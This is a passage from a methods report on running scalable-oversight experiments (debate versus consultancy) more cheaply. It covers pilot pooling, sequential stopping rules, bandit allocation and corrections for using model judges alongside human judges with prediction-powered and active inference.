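Including pilot judgments in the final analysis uses data the researcher has already paid for, but adding 50 of them to 1,000 others shrinks the standard error by only about 2%. Including them is more attractive when judges are scarce, as in the COVID-19 study, where only about one in ten people screened qualified.

The main objection to pooling pilot data with the main study's data is that pilots usually lead to changes. The two coding pilots used different questions, models and prompts, so even their results shouldn't be averaged together. Pooling also biases the final result if the team used the pilot's result to decide whether to continue. Suppose debate has no advantage, and a team continues only if the pilot favors debate by at least one standard error. About 9% of the studies that continue will then find a significant difference, instead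 of 5%, if the pilot makes up a quarter of the pooled data, and about 7% will if it makes up a tenth (own calculation). Analyzing only the new data keeps the rate at 5%.

Choosing the analysis after seeing the pilot does more damage than dropping unpromising pilots. Seetahul and colleagues describe "pilot-hacking", in which researchers try several analyses on the early data, keep the one with the smallest p-value, collect more data and apply that analysis to all of it, early data included. They cite simulations in which this produced significant results far more effectively than dropping pilots did. On the research methods blog Data Colada, Simonsohn and colleagues point out that dropping pilots can increase the number of participants needed to get a false positive.

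Researchers can safely pool pilot data with data from the main study if they commit to it in advance, change nothing after the pilot and decide whether to continue without looking at which protocol is ahead. They can base that decision on timing, exclusions and comprehension. If they also want to look at the verdicts, they need a planned interim analysis with a stricter threshold for significance. In every other case, they should keep the pilot data separate and report them along with any versions of the task that failed. *A call for greater transparency in piloting* (2025) notes that researchers don't report pilots systematically, so other teams may pay to discover the same flaws.

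## Stopping early and moving judgments to where they are needed

A researcher who fixes the number of judgments in advance pays for all of them, even if the first half would have settled the question. Checking the results along the way and stopping as soon as the difference is significant can save money, but it makes false findings more likely if the researcher uses the ordinary significance threshold.

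Even if debate has no advantage over consultancy, the measured difference drifts up and down as judgments arrive, and each extra check makes it more likely that one of them will find a difference more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A single test at the end has a 5% risk of a false finding, and adding a test halfway raises the risk to about 8% (own calculation). According to *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, the risk is 14% with five equally spaced tests, 37% with 100 and 53% with 1,000.

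Researchers can look at incoming data for reasons other than testing the effect without raising the risk of a false finding. Liu and colleagues released their detective study in stages over 14 days and paused after 20, 80 and 160 participants to check for problems with data quality. These checks needed no stricter significance threshold. If the researchers had also tested the effect of manipulation at each checkpoint and at the end, using the ordinary threshold, the risk of a false finding would have been about 15% (own calculation).

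### Two looks at the data

An **interim analysis** is a test that the researcher plans before the study and runs before all the data are in. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each test needs a stricter threshold. With one look halfway and one at the end, there are two common choices:

- **Pocock:** the difference must be at least 2.18 standard errors from zero at either look.
- **O'Brien-Fleming:** the difference must be at least 2.80 standard errors from zero halfway, or 1.98 at the end.

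Some software uses a slightly different version of O'Brien-Fleming, with thresholds of 2.96 and 1.97.

The earlier study needs 514 judgments for 80% power to detect a gap between 74% and 84%. Keeping that power with two looks raises the maximum to 518 judgments with O'Brien-Fleming or 572 with Pocock. The study would sometimes stop halfway, so the table shows the average number it would use.

| True gap (own calculation) | One test | O'Brien-Fleming | Pocock |
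|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 514 | 517 | 564 |
| 5 points | 514 | 510 | 538 |
| 10 points | 514 | 464 | 439 |
| 15 points | 514 | 351 | 322 |

If the true gap is ten points, O'Brien-Fleming saves an average of 50 judgments, which is $250 at $5 per judgment or $2,500 at $50. Pocock saves 75, but if debate has no advantage, Pocock uses 50 more than a single test would. *An information metric for comparing and assessing informative interim decisions* (2025) reports the same pattern for clinical trials, with O'Brien-Fleming needing fewer participants when the effect is small and Pocock needing fewer when it is large. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020) reports that O'Brien-Fleming typically saves about 15%, and that a trial that never stops early usually needs about 10% more participants than one without interim looks.

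O'Brien-Fleming is the safer default for oversight experiments, because the early look adds almost nothing to the study's cost if it doesn't lead to a stop. When judgments are cheap, though, an expected saving of $250 may not justify the time it takes to pause the study and run the analysis.

The looks don't have to happen exactly on schedule. An **alpha-spending function** sets how much of the 5% risk the researcher may use by each point in the study, and software recalculates the thresholds from the number of judgments actually collected. In an example from *Sequential Analysis*, a researcher planned to look after 66 of 198 participants but looked after 76 instead. The threshold for that look changed from p < 0.023 to p < 0.025, and the later thresholds became slightly stricter. This works only if the results so far don't influence when the researcher looks.

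The thresholds also assume that each new batch of data is independent of the last. If the same 20 judges return after the interim look, their individual strengths and weaknesses affect both halves. Recruiting new judges for the second half avoids this, and using new questions avoids the same problem with differences between questions.

### A significant first wave

The second study by Recchia and colleagues shows how much can depend on the threshold. They paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to research 48 questions each about law, surgery and Lojban. All participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received research guidelines that the model had written to help them check its answer.

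The researchers recruited in two waves for logistical reasons, and 67 people completed the first. In that wave, accuracy was 72% with the guidelines and 74% without them (p = 0.027). In the second wave, accuracy was 75% with the guidelines and 74% without them (p = 0.54). For both waves together, the p-value was 0.19.

The researchers had not planned to stop after the first wave. If they had stopped then, they would have saved about $33,000 in base pay and reported that the guidelines made people less accurate. The first-wave difference was about 2.2 standard errors from zero, just enough to cross Pocock's threshold. The O'Brien-Fleming threshold would have been about 2.5 at that point, so a study using it would have continued (own calculation).

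However, the researchers rewrote the instructions for the second wave and introduced a bonus of $15 for each correct answer. These changes may have made the guidelines less harmful, or the first result may have been chance. The difference between the waves has a p-value of roughly 0.07 (own calculation, assuming groups of equal size), so the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Keeping the instructions and pay the same would have allowed a simpler conclusion.

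None of the oversight studies described so far reports a planned interim test of its main result. The evidence that such tests save money comes mainly from clinical trials, simulations and evaluations of AI models.

### Stopping when success is unlikely

A study can also stop for **futility**, which means it is unlikely to find the effect it was designed to find. A simple rule is to stop halfway if debate is doing no better than consultancy. If debate had no advantage, this rule would stop the O'Brien-Fleming study above about half of the time and reduce the average number of judgments from 517 to about 390. If debate had a true ten-point advantage, the rule would stop the study by mistake only about 2% of the time. Most of those stopped studies would have failed to find the effect anyway, so power falls by less than half a percentage point (own calculation).

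Other rules use **conditional power**, the probability of a significant final result given the data so far. Suppose debate is two points ahead halfway through the study. If its true advantage is ten points, the chance of a significant final result is about 34%. If its true advantage is only the two points observed, the chance is about 2% (own calculation). *Sequential Analysis* warns that the original expectation may be too optimistic and that the observed effect is very uncertain, so the researcher has to choose the assumption and the cutoff for stopping before the study begins.

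A rule that stops the study whenever debate is behind also prevents it from showing that debate misleads judges. A researcher who wants to detect harm needs a rule that stops the study only when the gap between the two protocols is small, whichever is ahead. Like any other non-significant result, a stop for futility doesn't show that the protocols are equal.

*Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalyzes a cancer trial and shows how the choice of thresholds affects the decision to stop early. A Pocock design with 503 planned events (cases in which the cancer progressed or the patient died) would have stopped for futility after 335. An O'Brien-Fleming design would have continued past its second look, but it needed only 393 events in total. Stopping at 335 would have saved 168 events compared with the full Pocock plan, but only 58 compared with the O'Brien-Fleming plan. A researcher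 who compares designs by how early they stop can easily overestimate the saving.

### A look after every judgment

A **confidence sequence** is a series of confidence intervals, one for each sample size, that lets a researcher check the results after every judgment. There is a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true value, however long the study continues, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that guarantee only at one sample size chosen in advance. The researcher can therefore stop whenever the results look convincing without raising the risk of a false finding, as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, developed versions that hold exactly at every sample size. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) introduced approximate versions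 that apply to more kinds of data.

The drawback of a confidence sequence is that it is wider than an ordinary confidence interval. With 257 judgments per protocol and accuracies of 74% and 84%, an ordinary interval extends 7.0 percentage points either side of the measured gap in accuracy. A common type of confidence sequence, tuned to be narrowest at about that sample size, extends 10.8 points (own calculation). It is about 55% wider and would need 2.4 times as many judgments to be as narrow as the ordinary interval.

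Whether this is worthwhile depends on how uncertain the researcher is about the size of the effect. If the true gap were ten points, at least half of the studies using this confidence sequence would stop within about 300 judgments per protocol, somewhat more than the 257 a single test requires. If the gap were 20 points, at least half would stop within about 70, whereas the two-look designs can't stop before 130.

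Researchers have begun to use similar methods to evaluate AI models. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) describes SOLD, a procedure for deciding whether an update has made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither, within a chosen tolerance. SOLD collects human labels one at a time and treats each test as a series of bets against the claim being tested. Each test starts with a stake of 1, and if the claim is true, no bet is favorable. The chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, so a researcher can check the stake after every label and reject the claim once it reaches 20. Because SOLD runs several tests at once, it requires a stake of 40. In simulations and on two datasets, it needed fewer labels than the methods it was compared with, partly because it uses a model's predictions to choose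 what people label.

An oversight experiment could make the same three-way decision, for example whether debate is better than consultancy, worse, or within five points of it. The researcher has to choose the tolerance, and *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) says that choosing it often takes statistical expertise or knowledge of the subject. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make model evaluation cheaper, notes that the saving is not guaranteed because it depends on how difficult the comparison is.

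*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends another option for describing how well a model performs, which is to stop once an estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. If the judgments are independent and scored as right or wrong, their number largely determines the precision, so this method gains little over fixing the number in advance. It is more useful when the researcher doesn't know how similar one judge's judgments will be.

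### Protocols with different prices

A researcher can also save money by giving the protocols unequal shares of the judgments. If two protocols A and B have standard deviations σA and σB and cost cA and cB per judgment, the most precise comparison for a given budget has:

nA / nB = (σA / √cA) / (σB / √cB)

Here nA and nB are the numbers of judgments. If debate costs $12, consultancy costs $5 and the standard deviations are equal, the ratio is √(5/12), or about 0.65 debate judgments for each consultancy judgment. With $5,000, the researcher would collect 253 debate judgments and 392 consultancy judgments instead of 294 of each. Collecting equal numbers would require about 5% more money for the same precision (own calculation).

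The gain is larger when prices differ more. To compare debates between people at $50 with AI debates at $9, the researcher would collect about 42 judgments of the human debates for every 100 of the AI debates. An equal split would cost 16% more. Differences in standard deviation matter much less for verdicts scored as right or wrong. At accuracies of 84% and 74%, adjusting the split for them saves less than 1%.

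The rule assumes that different judges work under each protocol. In a paired design, an extra consultancy without a matching debate adds little, so equal numbers of each are usually better. The prices should include only the cost of another judgment, not money already spent preparing questions.

When several protocols share one comparison condition, that condition should get more judgments because every comparison depends on it. If four versions of debate are each compared with the same consultancy condition, and judgments cost the same in every condition, the best split gives consultancy twice as many judgments as each version of debate. This saves about 10% compared with five equal groups (own calculation).

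### More judges for disputed questions

Adaptive allocation can also decide how many people answer each question. This is most useful when a researcher needs to establish the correct answers, for instance by paying experts to check an answer key. For questions with two possible answers, the procedure could be:

1. Two people answer each question independently.
2. If they agree, the researcher accepts their answer.
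3. If they disagree, more people answer one at a time until one answer is two votes ahead.
4. If neither answer is two votes ahead after eight people, the researcher rewrites or drops the question.

If each person is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the procedure needs an average of 3.1 people per question, leaves 2% of questions unresolved and gets 90% of the rest right. A majority vote of five people on every question is equally accurate. At the $58 per expert check used earlier for GPQA, 200 questions would cost about $36,000 with the procedure and $58,000 with the five-person vote (own calculation).

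Stopping early saves money by avoiding extra judgments on questions where they probably wouldn't change the answer. But people can agree on a wrong answer. If a question misleads three people out of four, the procedure is wrong in 90% of the cases where it reaches an answer, often after only two votes. Sending a random tenth of the agreed questions to more people would expose some of these errors.

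The same procedure gives misleading estimates of average accuracy, because the disputed questions are harder than the rest and receive more judgments. Suppose half of the questions are easy, and judges get 95% of them right under either protocol. On the hard half, they get 53% right with consultancy and 73% with debate, so true average accuracy is 74% and 84%. Two judges answer each question under each protocol, and four more answer it wherever the first two disagree. Averaging all the judgments then gives about 69% for consultancy and 82% for debate, so a ten-point gap looks like 13 points. Collecting data on more questions would not remove this bias.

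Averaging the judgments on each question first, so that every question counts equally, doesn't work either. It gives about 76% and 88%. If the first two judges are both right by luck, nobody else answers the question, so it keeps its perfect score.

The simplest correction is to calculate average accuracy from only the first two judgments on each question. To use later judgments too, the researcher has to choose which questions receive them at random, with known probabilities. For example, all disputed questions and a random tenth of the agreed ones could go to additional judges. When averaging the additional judgments, the researcher then counts each one on an agreed question ten times, which restores the original mix of questions.

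Such weights can make the estimate unstable. Zhou and colleagues examine Neyman allocation, a standard rule that samples answers in proportion to their expected variation and so rarely labels those a model is confident about. If one of these answers is wrong, its large weight can distort the estimate. They show that stopping a test as soon as the evidence is conclusive can take far more labels under this rule than under their own. In an oversight experiment, giving every agreed question at least a one in ten chance of selection keeps any single judgment from counting more than ten times.

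An oversight researcher who already has an answer key usually has little reason to use these methods for the main comparison, because collecting judgments on new questions usually adds more precision than repeating judgments on old ones.

### Choosing among many versions of a protocol

A team may want to test eight versions of debate, for example with different lengths or instructions, before comparing the best one with consultancy. **Bandit methods** shift judgments toward the versions that are doing well. In Thompson sampling, a well-known bandit method, the researcher randomly draws a plausible accuracy for each version, based on the data so far, and assigns the next judge to the version with the highest draw. Because the draws are random, versions whose accuracy is still uncertain also get a judge occasionally.

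In *Active Inference with People*, Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026) tested a related method in simulations and with 200 human participants. The method identified the best of several treatments up to three times as accurately as a fixed design. In a second experiment, they matched test questions to each participant's estimated ability and needed 30% to 40% fewer trials to measure it. A researcher who screens judges with a reasoning test could save time in the same way.

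The best method depends on the goal, as Gautheron and colleagues point out. In a medical trial, giving more patients the better treatment is valuable in itself. A judge in an oversight experiment doesn't benefit from getting the better protocol, so the researcher can concentrate on finding the best one. A simple way is to test all eight versions, drop the worse half, and repeat until one is left. With 800 judgments spread evenly over three rounds, the last two versions would have about 233 judgments each, compared with 100 in a fixed design. The standard error of the difference between them would be about 4.0 points instead of 6.1 (own calculation, at 75% accuracy).

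A bandit method may find the best protocol without measuring precisely how much better it is. Measuring debate's advantage over consultancy also requires a precise estimate of consultancy's accuracy, but consultancy may receive few judgments if it does badly. If the best version of debate had 600 judgments and consultancy only 60, the standard error of the gap would be 5.9 percentage points. Splitting the same 660 judgments equally would reduce it to 3.4 points.

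The winner's score also tends to be too high. If eight versions all had a true accuracy of 75% and got 100 judgments each, the best of them would score about 81% on average. Li, Rafferty and colleagues (2026) describe another bias, caused by bandit methods, in *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery*. If one of two equally good versions has bad luck at first, the method stops choosing it, so its score stays too low. The other version keeps receiving judgments, and the gap between them looks real. In one of their simulations, an ordinary test with a 5% threshold found a false difference 10.8% of the time.

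Their correction simulates the same bandit method many times with versions that are all equally good, and records how large the test statistic gets by chance. The threshold is the value that the simulated statistic exceeds 5% of the time. This brought the false-positive rate in the same example back to 4.9%. It doesn't recover lost power, and Li and colleagues note that Thompson sampling needs many more observations than an equal split to reach the same power.

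A researcher can avoid most of these problems by splitting the budget between the two goals. The first part goes to choosing a version, by whatever method finds the best one fastest. The rest goes to comparing that version with consultancy, using new judges and new questions, with each condition's share of judgments fixed in advance. The final estimate uses only the data from the second part.

### Early stops, changing conditions and late results

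Even with the right thresholds, a study that stops early usually exaggerates the effect, because it stops only when the measured gap is large. In the earlier example with a true gap of ten points, O'Brien-Fleming stops halfway only if the measured gap is at least about 14 points, and the average measured gap in those studies is 17. With Pocock, the average is 14 (own calculation). The conclusion that debate is better is still as reliable as planned, and only the estimated size of its advantage is affected. *Sequential Analysis* recommends reporting an adjusted estimate alongside the ordinary one where software can calculate it. The ordinary estimate is still useful for combining studies. Studies that stop early are smaller and get less weight, so the average across many studies is accurate.

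All of these methods work badly if conditions change during the experiment. *Knowing When to Stop* warns that changes in the model or an adaptive choice of items may invalidate a stopping decision. Changes distort comparisons most when each protocol's share of the judgments also changes. Suppose two versions of debate are equally good, and each gets 200 judgments at 70% accuracy. The company that runs the model then updates it, accuracy rises to 80% for both, and a bandit method gives the first version 360 of the next 400 judgments. Overall accuracy is then 76.4% for the first version and 71.7% for the second, although the two were equally accurate both before and after the update (own calculation). Comparing them separately for each period removes the false gap. Keeping the same model version for the whole study and running all protocols side by side in every batch is safer still.

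Stopping early saves less if many judgments are already under way. *Two-Stage Design with Sample Size Re-estimation Using gsDesign* (2026) gives the example of a trial that would need 290 participants without an interim look. If 75 more people have enrolled but have no results yet when the researchers look at the first half's results, stopping saves about 70 participants instead of 145 (own arithmetic).

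Most online judges finish within an hour, so researchers can pause recruitment before each look and wait for everyone to finish. This is harder in studies like the second one by Recchia and colleagues, in which each person worked on 48 questions over several weeks. Someone who has completed 30 questions when the study stops has already earned $525, and the remaining answers may still be worth collecting. The researcher should decide beforehand whether people who have started will finish, and how their answers will enter the analysis, because late results can make a significant difference non-significant. *Design and Analysis of Group Sequential Trials for Repeated Measurements*, by Baayen, Blanche and colleagues, is a tutorial for trials in which some participants are unfinished at a look. Simulations in *Two-stage group-sequential designs with delayed responses* suggest that the choice of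 method affects power less with O'Brien-Fleming thresholds than with Pocock's, since a study that requires strong evidence to stop halfway rarely does so by a narrow margin.

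## Combining human judgments with cheaper model judgments

A language model can judge a debate for a few cents, while a human judgment costs several dollars. Some researchers therefore use only model judges. Others use a model judge to make a small number of human judgments more useful.

### Experiments without human judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used models in place of people to save money and time. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions with images. Gemini Pro 1.5, then Google's strongest model, argued for the answers, and four models of different ability judged. The whole study took about five million model calls. Human judges would have had to make 3,456 judgments to cover each question once for debate and twice for consultancy, which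 was run once for each answer. At the $6.88 per judgment estimated earlier for an online judge, this would have cost about $23,800 and covered only one group of judges and one version of each protocol.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. Compared with answering alone, debate helped all but the weakest judge on reading tasks where the text was hidden from the judge. On text tasks where the judge could see everything, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made both the weakest and the strongest judge less accurate. Extra turns, worked examples and a different speaking order had little effect.

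The differences between judges make it hard to say what people would have done. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training prepared their model judges more for answering questions than for weighing arguments, which may not be true of people. They list the lack of human judges as a limitation and propose a human study as future work.

Their models are now old, but results with newer ones also depend on the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and judges checked the reasoning much less often after seeing the critic's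 response. Only an experiment with human judges can show whether people check a critic's claims or take them on trust.

Researchers can still use such studies to choose what to test with people. In the same paper, a single critique worked about as well as a debate with rebuttals. If people also need only one critique, each judgment would take less of their time.

### How closely model judges follow people

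Most comparisons of model and human judges come from outside oversight research. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had thirteen models mark answers to trivia questions, an easy task on which people almost always agreed. Only the largest models came close to the human marks, and even their scores for a set of answers could differ from the human scores by 5 points. Ranking the nine models that had answered the questions was easier, since checking whether each response contained a reference answer gave almost the same order as the human marks.

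In more recent studies, model judges come closer to matching the level of agreement between people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a model judge decided whether 90 responses broke a given rule. The model agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, though 90 responses are too few to measure such a small gap. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found that some models rate debate speeches as consistently with people as people do with one another, but that strong models tended to give lower scores.

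These comparisons use the human verdict as the standard, whereas oversight experiments score people against an answer key. To be a useful substitute for people, a model judge would have to be misled by the same debates that mislead them, so a more accurate model can be a worse one.

### Equal averages, different verdicts

The COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues used model judges as well as 68 people. Some model judges had a persona that copied a participant's age, politics and beliefs about the virus, and others had none. With debate, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time with a persona and 69.8% without one, compared with 70.1% for people. The persona, which was meant to make the model more human, moved its average accuracy about 8 points further from the human average. Using the judges with personas to estimate human accuracy would have produced an error almost as large as debate's advantage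 over consultancy.

The default judge looks like an excellent substitute until its verdicts are compared with people's one session at a time. They agreed in only 67.9% of debates. Two judges with these accuracies would agree 58% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. If the accuracies and the agreement rate cover the same 448 sessions, the verdicts divide roughly as follows:

| Debate sessions (own calculation) | Model right | Model wrong |
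|---|---|---|
| Person right | 241 | 73 |
| Person wrong | 71 | 63 |

The averages match because the 73 sessions in which only the person was right roughly balance the 71 in which only the model was. The correlation between the person being right and the model being right was about 0.24. With personas, agreement was 66.1% and the correlation was about 0.12. The model would therefore predict poorly which debates mislead people.

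A match under one protocol also doesn't imply a match under another. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was right in 70.7% of debates, but it was 19 points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, compared with 10 points for people. An experiment using only that judge would have estimated an effect nearly twice as large as the one for people.

### Correcting the model with a random sample of people

A researcher can use an imperfect model judge safely by measuring its errors. This is the idea of **prediction-powered inference**, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientific data in general. In an oversight experiment, it would work like this:

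1. A model judges all N debates, and each verdict scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong.
2. People judge a random sample of n of them.
3. The researcher calculates how much higher the model scored than people on that sample.
4. The researcher subtracts this gap from the model's average over all N debates.

In symbols:

estimated human accuracy = (average model score on all N) − (average of model score − human score on the n)

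Suppose the model is right in 80% of 2,000 debates. In a random sample of 200 of them, the model is right in 82% and people are right in 75%. The gap is 7 points, so the estimate of people's accuracy across all 2,000 debates is 80 − 7 = 73%. This is below the 75% that people scored because the model did slightly better on the sample than overall, which suggests that the sample was a little easy.

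An inaccurate model doesn't bias the estimate, because the correction removes the model's average error. But it can make the estimate less precise, since this simple version doesn't scale down the model's noise. If human and model scores vary equally and model scores are plentiful, the variance is 2(1 − r) times what it would be without the model, where r is the correlation between the two scores. When r is below 0.5, the estimate is more precise without the model.

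Scaling the correction solves this problem:

estimated human accuracy = human average on the n − λ × (model average on the n − model average on all N)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple version. The best value is r times the standard deviation of the human scores divided by that of the model scores, so a weak model gets little weight. The variance then becomes:

variance = (variance of one human judgment) × [(1 − r²)/n + r²/N]

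When N is much larger than n, the second term almost disappears, and using the model multiplies the variance by about 1 − r². A correlation of 0.6 gives a factor of 0.64, so the researcher needs about 36% fewer human judgments. The table applies this reduction to the 257 judgments per protocol needed to detect a gap between 74% and 84%.

| Correlation r (own calculation) | Simple correction | Scaled correction | Saving with scaling |
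|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 452 | 253 | 1% |
| 0.24 | 391 | 242 | 6% |
| 0.4 | 308 | 216 | 16% |
| 0.6 | 206 | 164 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 103 | 93 | 64% |

The first two rows show the correlations from the COVID-19 debates. With the default judge, the 448 human sessions would have been equivalent to about 475 sessions, a gain of roughly $160 at the estimated $6.11 per session.

A model may not be able to reach a correlation of 0.6 with single human verdicts, because two people can read the same debate and disagree. The best possible model would predict, for each debate, the share of people who get it right. If that share averages 75% and varies between debates with a standard deviation of 20 points, this model would reach a correlation of only 0.46 and save 21%. A correlation of 0.6, which saves 36%, would require a standard deviation of 26 points (own calculation). A model that gives a probability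 usually comes closer to this limit than one that gives a verdict.

The saving also shrinks when each person judges many debates, because the model can't predict how skilled a particular judge is. With ten judgments per judge and a correlation of 0.1 between judgments by the same judge, the saving in the 0.6 row falls from 36% to about 19% (own calculation).

### Choosing which debates people judge

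A random sample spends some human judgments on debates where the model would have predicted the verdict correctly anyway. **Active inference**, which Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, introduced, gives people more of the cases where the model is uncertain. Each case i gets a known probability πᵢ of going to a person, and the estimate is:

estimated human accuracy = average over all N of [model score + (human score − model score)/πᵢ if a person judged case i]

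Dividing by πᵢ undoes the uneven selection, as the earlier weights for disputed questions did.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 AI debates and can afford 100 human judgments. The model labels half of the debates clear and half unclear, and people disagree with it on 2% of the clear ones and 18% of the unclear ones. The best sampling probability for each group is proportional to the square root of the model's mean squared error, which gives 25 clear debates and 75 unclear ones. This reduces the variance by about 18% compared with choosing 100 debates at random. If the labels were reversed, so that the model erred more often on the clear debates, the same split would increase the variance by about 80% and make the estimate less precise than one that ignored the model (own calculation, using the simple correction and 75% human accuracy).

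Zrnic and Candès tested active inference on a survey about how Joe Biden and Donald Trump communicated after the 2020 election. Their model predicted each person's approval from details such as age and party. For equally precise results, active inference needed over 85% fewer answers than an ordinary sample for Biden and over 70% fewer for Trump. But it needed only about 25% fewer than prediction-powered inference on a random sample, so most of the gain came from the predictions rather than from choosing whom to ask. Party loyalty probably predicts approval of a politician far better than a model judge predicts a person's verdict on a debate.

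When they trained the model on only ten answers, active inference did worse than random sampling. Retraining after every 100 new answers fixed this. As a safeguard, they also mix the selection rule with random sampling. If half of the probability comes from a uniform 10% rate, every case has at least a 5% chance of selection and no correction has a weight above 20. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) and Ma and Candès's *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) address the same weakness. OPAL learns a smooth selection rule from noisy uncertainty scores instead of using the scores directly.

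In oversight experiments, a model judge may be certain of the right answer in exactly the debates where a skilled liar misleads people. Its confidence is then useless for choosing which debates people should judge. The researcher needs a separate model to predict how likely people are to disagree with the judge, ideally trained on verdicts from an earlier study.

### What an extra transcript may cost

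The 1 − r² rule treats model scores as free, but a model can judge only a debate that exists. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how many cases to send to the expensive rater when both raters cost money. For random sampling and a model score scaled to predict the human one as well as possible, their formula becomes:

share of cases for people = √[(cₘ/cₕ) × (1 − r²)/r²]

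Here cₕ is the price of a human verdict, and cₘ is the price of the transcript and model verdict that each case needs before a person sees it. The model is worth using only if r² is greater than cₘ/(cₕ + cₘ). Otherwise, people should judge every case.

The next table assumes a correlation of 0.6, $6.88 per human judgment and 5 cents per model verdict. The saving is relative to the cost of paying for the same kind of transcripts and having people judge all of them.

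| Source of extra transcripts (own calculation) | Share of cases for people | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Existing transcripts, free | 11% | 28% |
| New AI debates at $0.75 | 45% | 9% |
| New AI debates at $5 | 100% | none |

Adding model judgments is of little use when the debaters are people, because the judge's time is a small part of the cost. At the lower estimate of $32 per debate, the judge's time accounts for about $6 and everything else for $26. An extra debate judged by a model alone would be worth paying for only if the model's verdicts had a correlation of about 0.9 or higher with human verdicts.

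The extra debates should also use new questions, which may add preparation costs. The method therefore suits researchers who already have many questions, AI debaters and prepared transcripts. In live debates, the model would have to judge a conversation that no person had taken part in.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive an active version of their rule, which always uses the expensive rater where the cheap one is very unreliable. It helps most when cases vary widely in difficulty. They warn that researchers have to estimate the model's errors before they have much data, so a real study will save less than the ideal.

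*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) combines several model judges at different prices and relies more on the expensive, accurate ones as the budget grows. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives a rule for checking afterward whether a budget was split well between cheap scores and expensive labels. The share of the budget spent on labels should equal the share of the variance that comes from having few of them. In the paper's example, which had 1,000 cheap scores and 50 labels that each cost about 16 times as much, the labels took about 44% of the money (own calculation), but their small number accounted for about 90% of the variance. Spending a larger share on labels would therefore have improved precision. These labels came from a stronger model, and the price ratio would usually be larger with human judges.

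### Conditions for a valid correction

The correction is unbiased only if the researcher knows the probability that each case would go to a person. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) meets this condition by using an independent random draw for each case. Letting judges pick their debates, or using whichever ones they finished first, would make the sample unrepresentative of the other debates. If people skip long debates and the model does unusually well on those, the measured gap between the model and people will be too small and the estimate for people too high.

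The researcher also has to choose the model judge and its instructions either before looking at the human verdicts or using separate data. Trying ten prompts and keeping the one that best matches the 200 human judgments would make the gap look smaller and more certain than it is. Each protocol also needs its own correction. Without personas, GPT-4o agreed with people in 67.9% of debates but only 52.2% of consultancies, so a correction based on debates would not apply to consultancies.

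A model judge that already knows the answers saves nothing, though it does not bias the result. If it is right about every debate, its score is always 1, so the score can't predict when people will be wrong. Before relying on a model judge, a researcher should have it answer the questions without any arguments to see whether it already knows the answers.

A pilot of 50 human judgments can show whether the method is worth setting up, but not exactly how much it would save. If the measured correlation is 0.2, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, which puts the saving at no more than about a quarter. A weak model judge may still be useful for a dry run before the pilot. In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) present a tool that turns a written study into a program and runs it with simulated participants, so researchers can find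 missing instructions and faulty analysis code before paying anyone. They caution that the simulated answers can't replace human evidence for claims about people.
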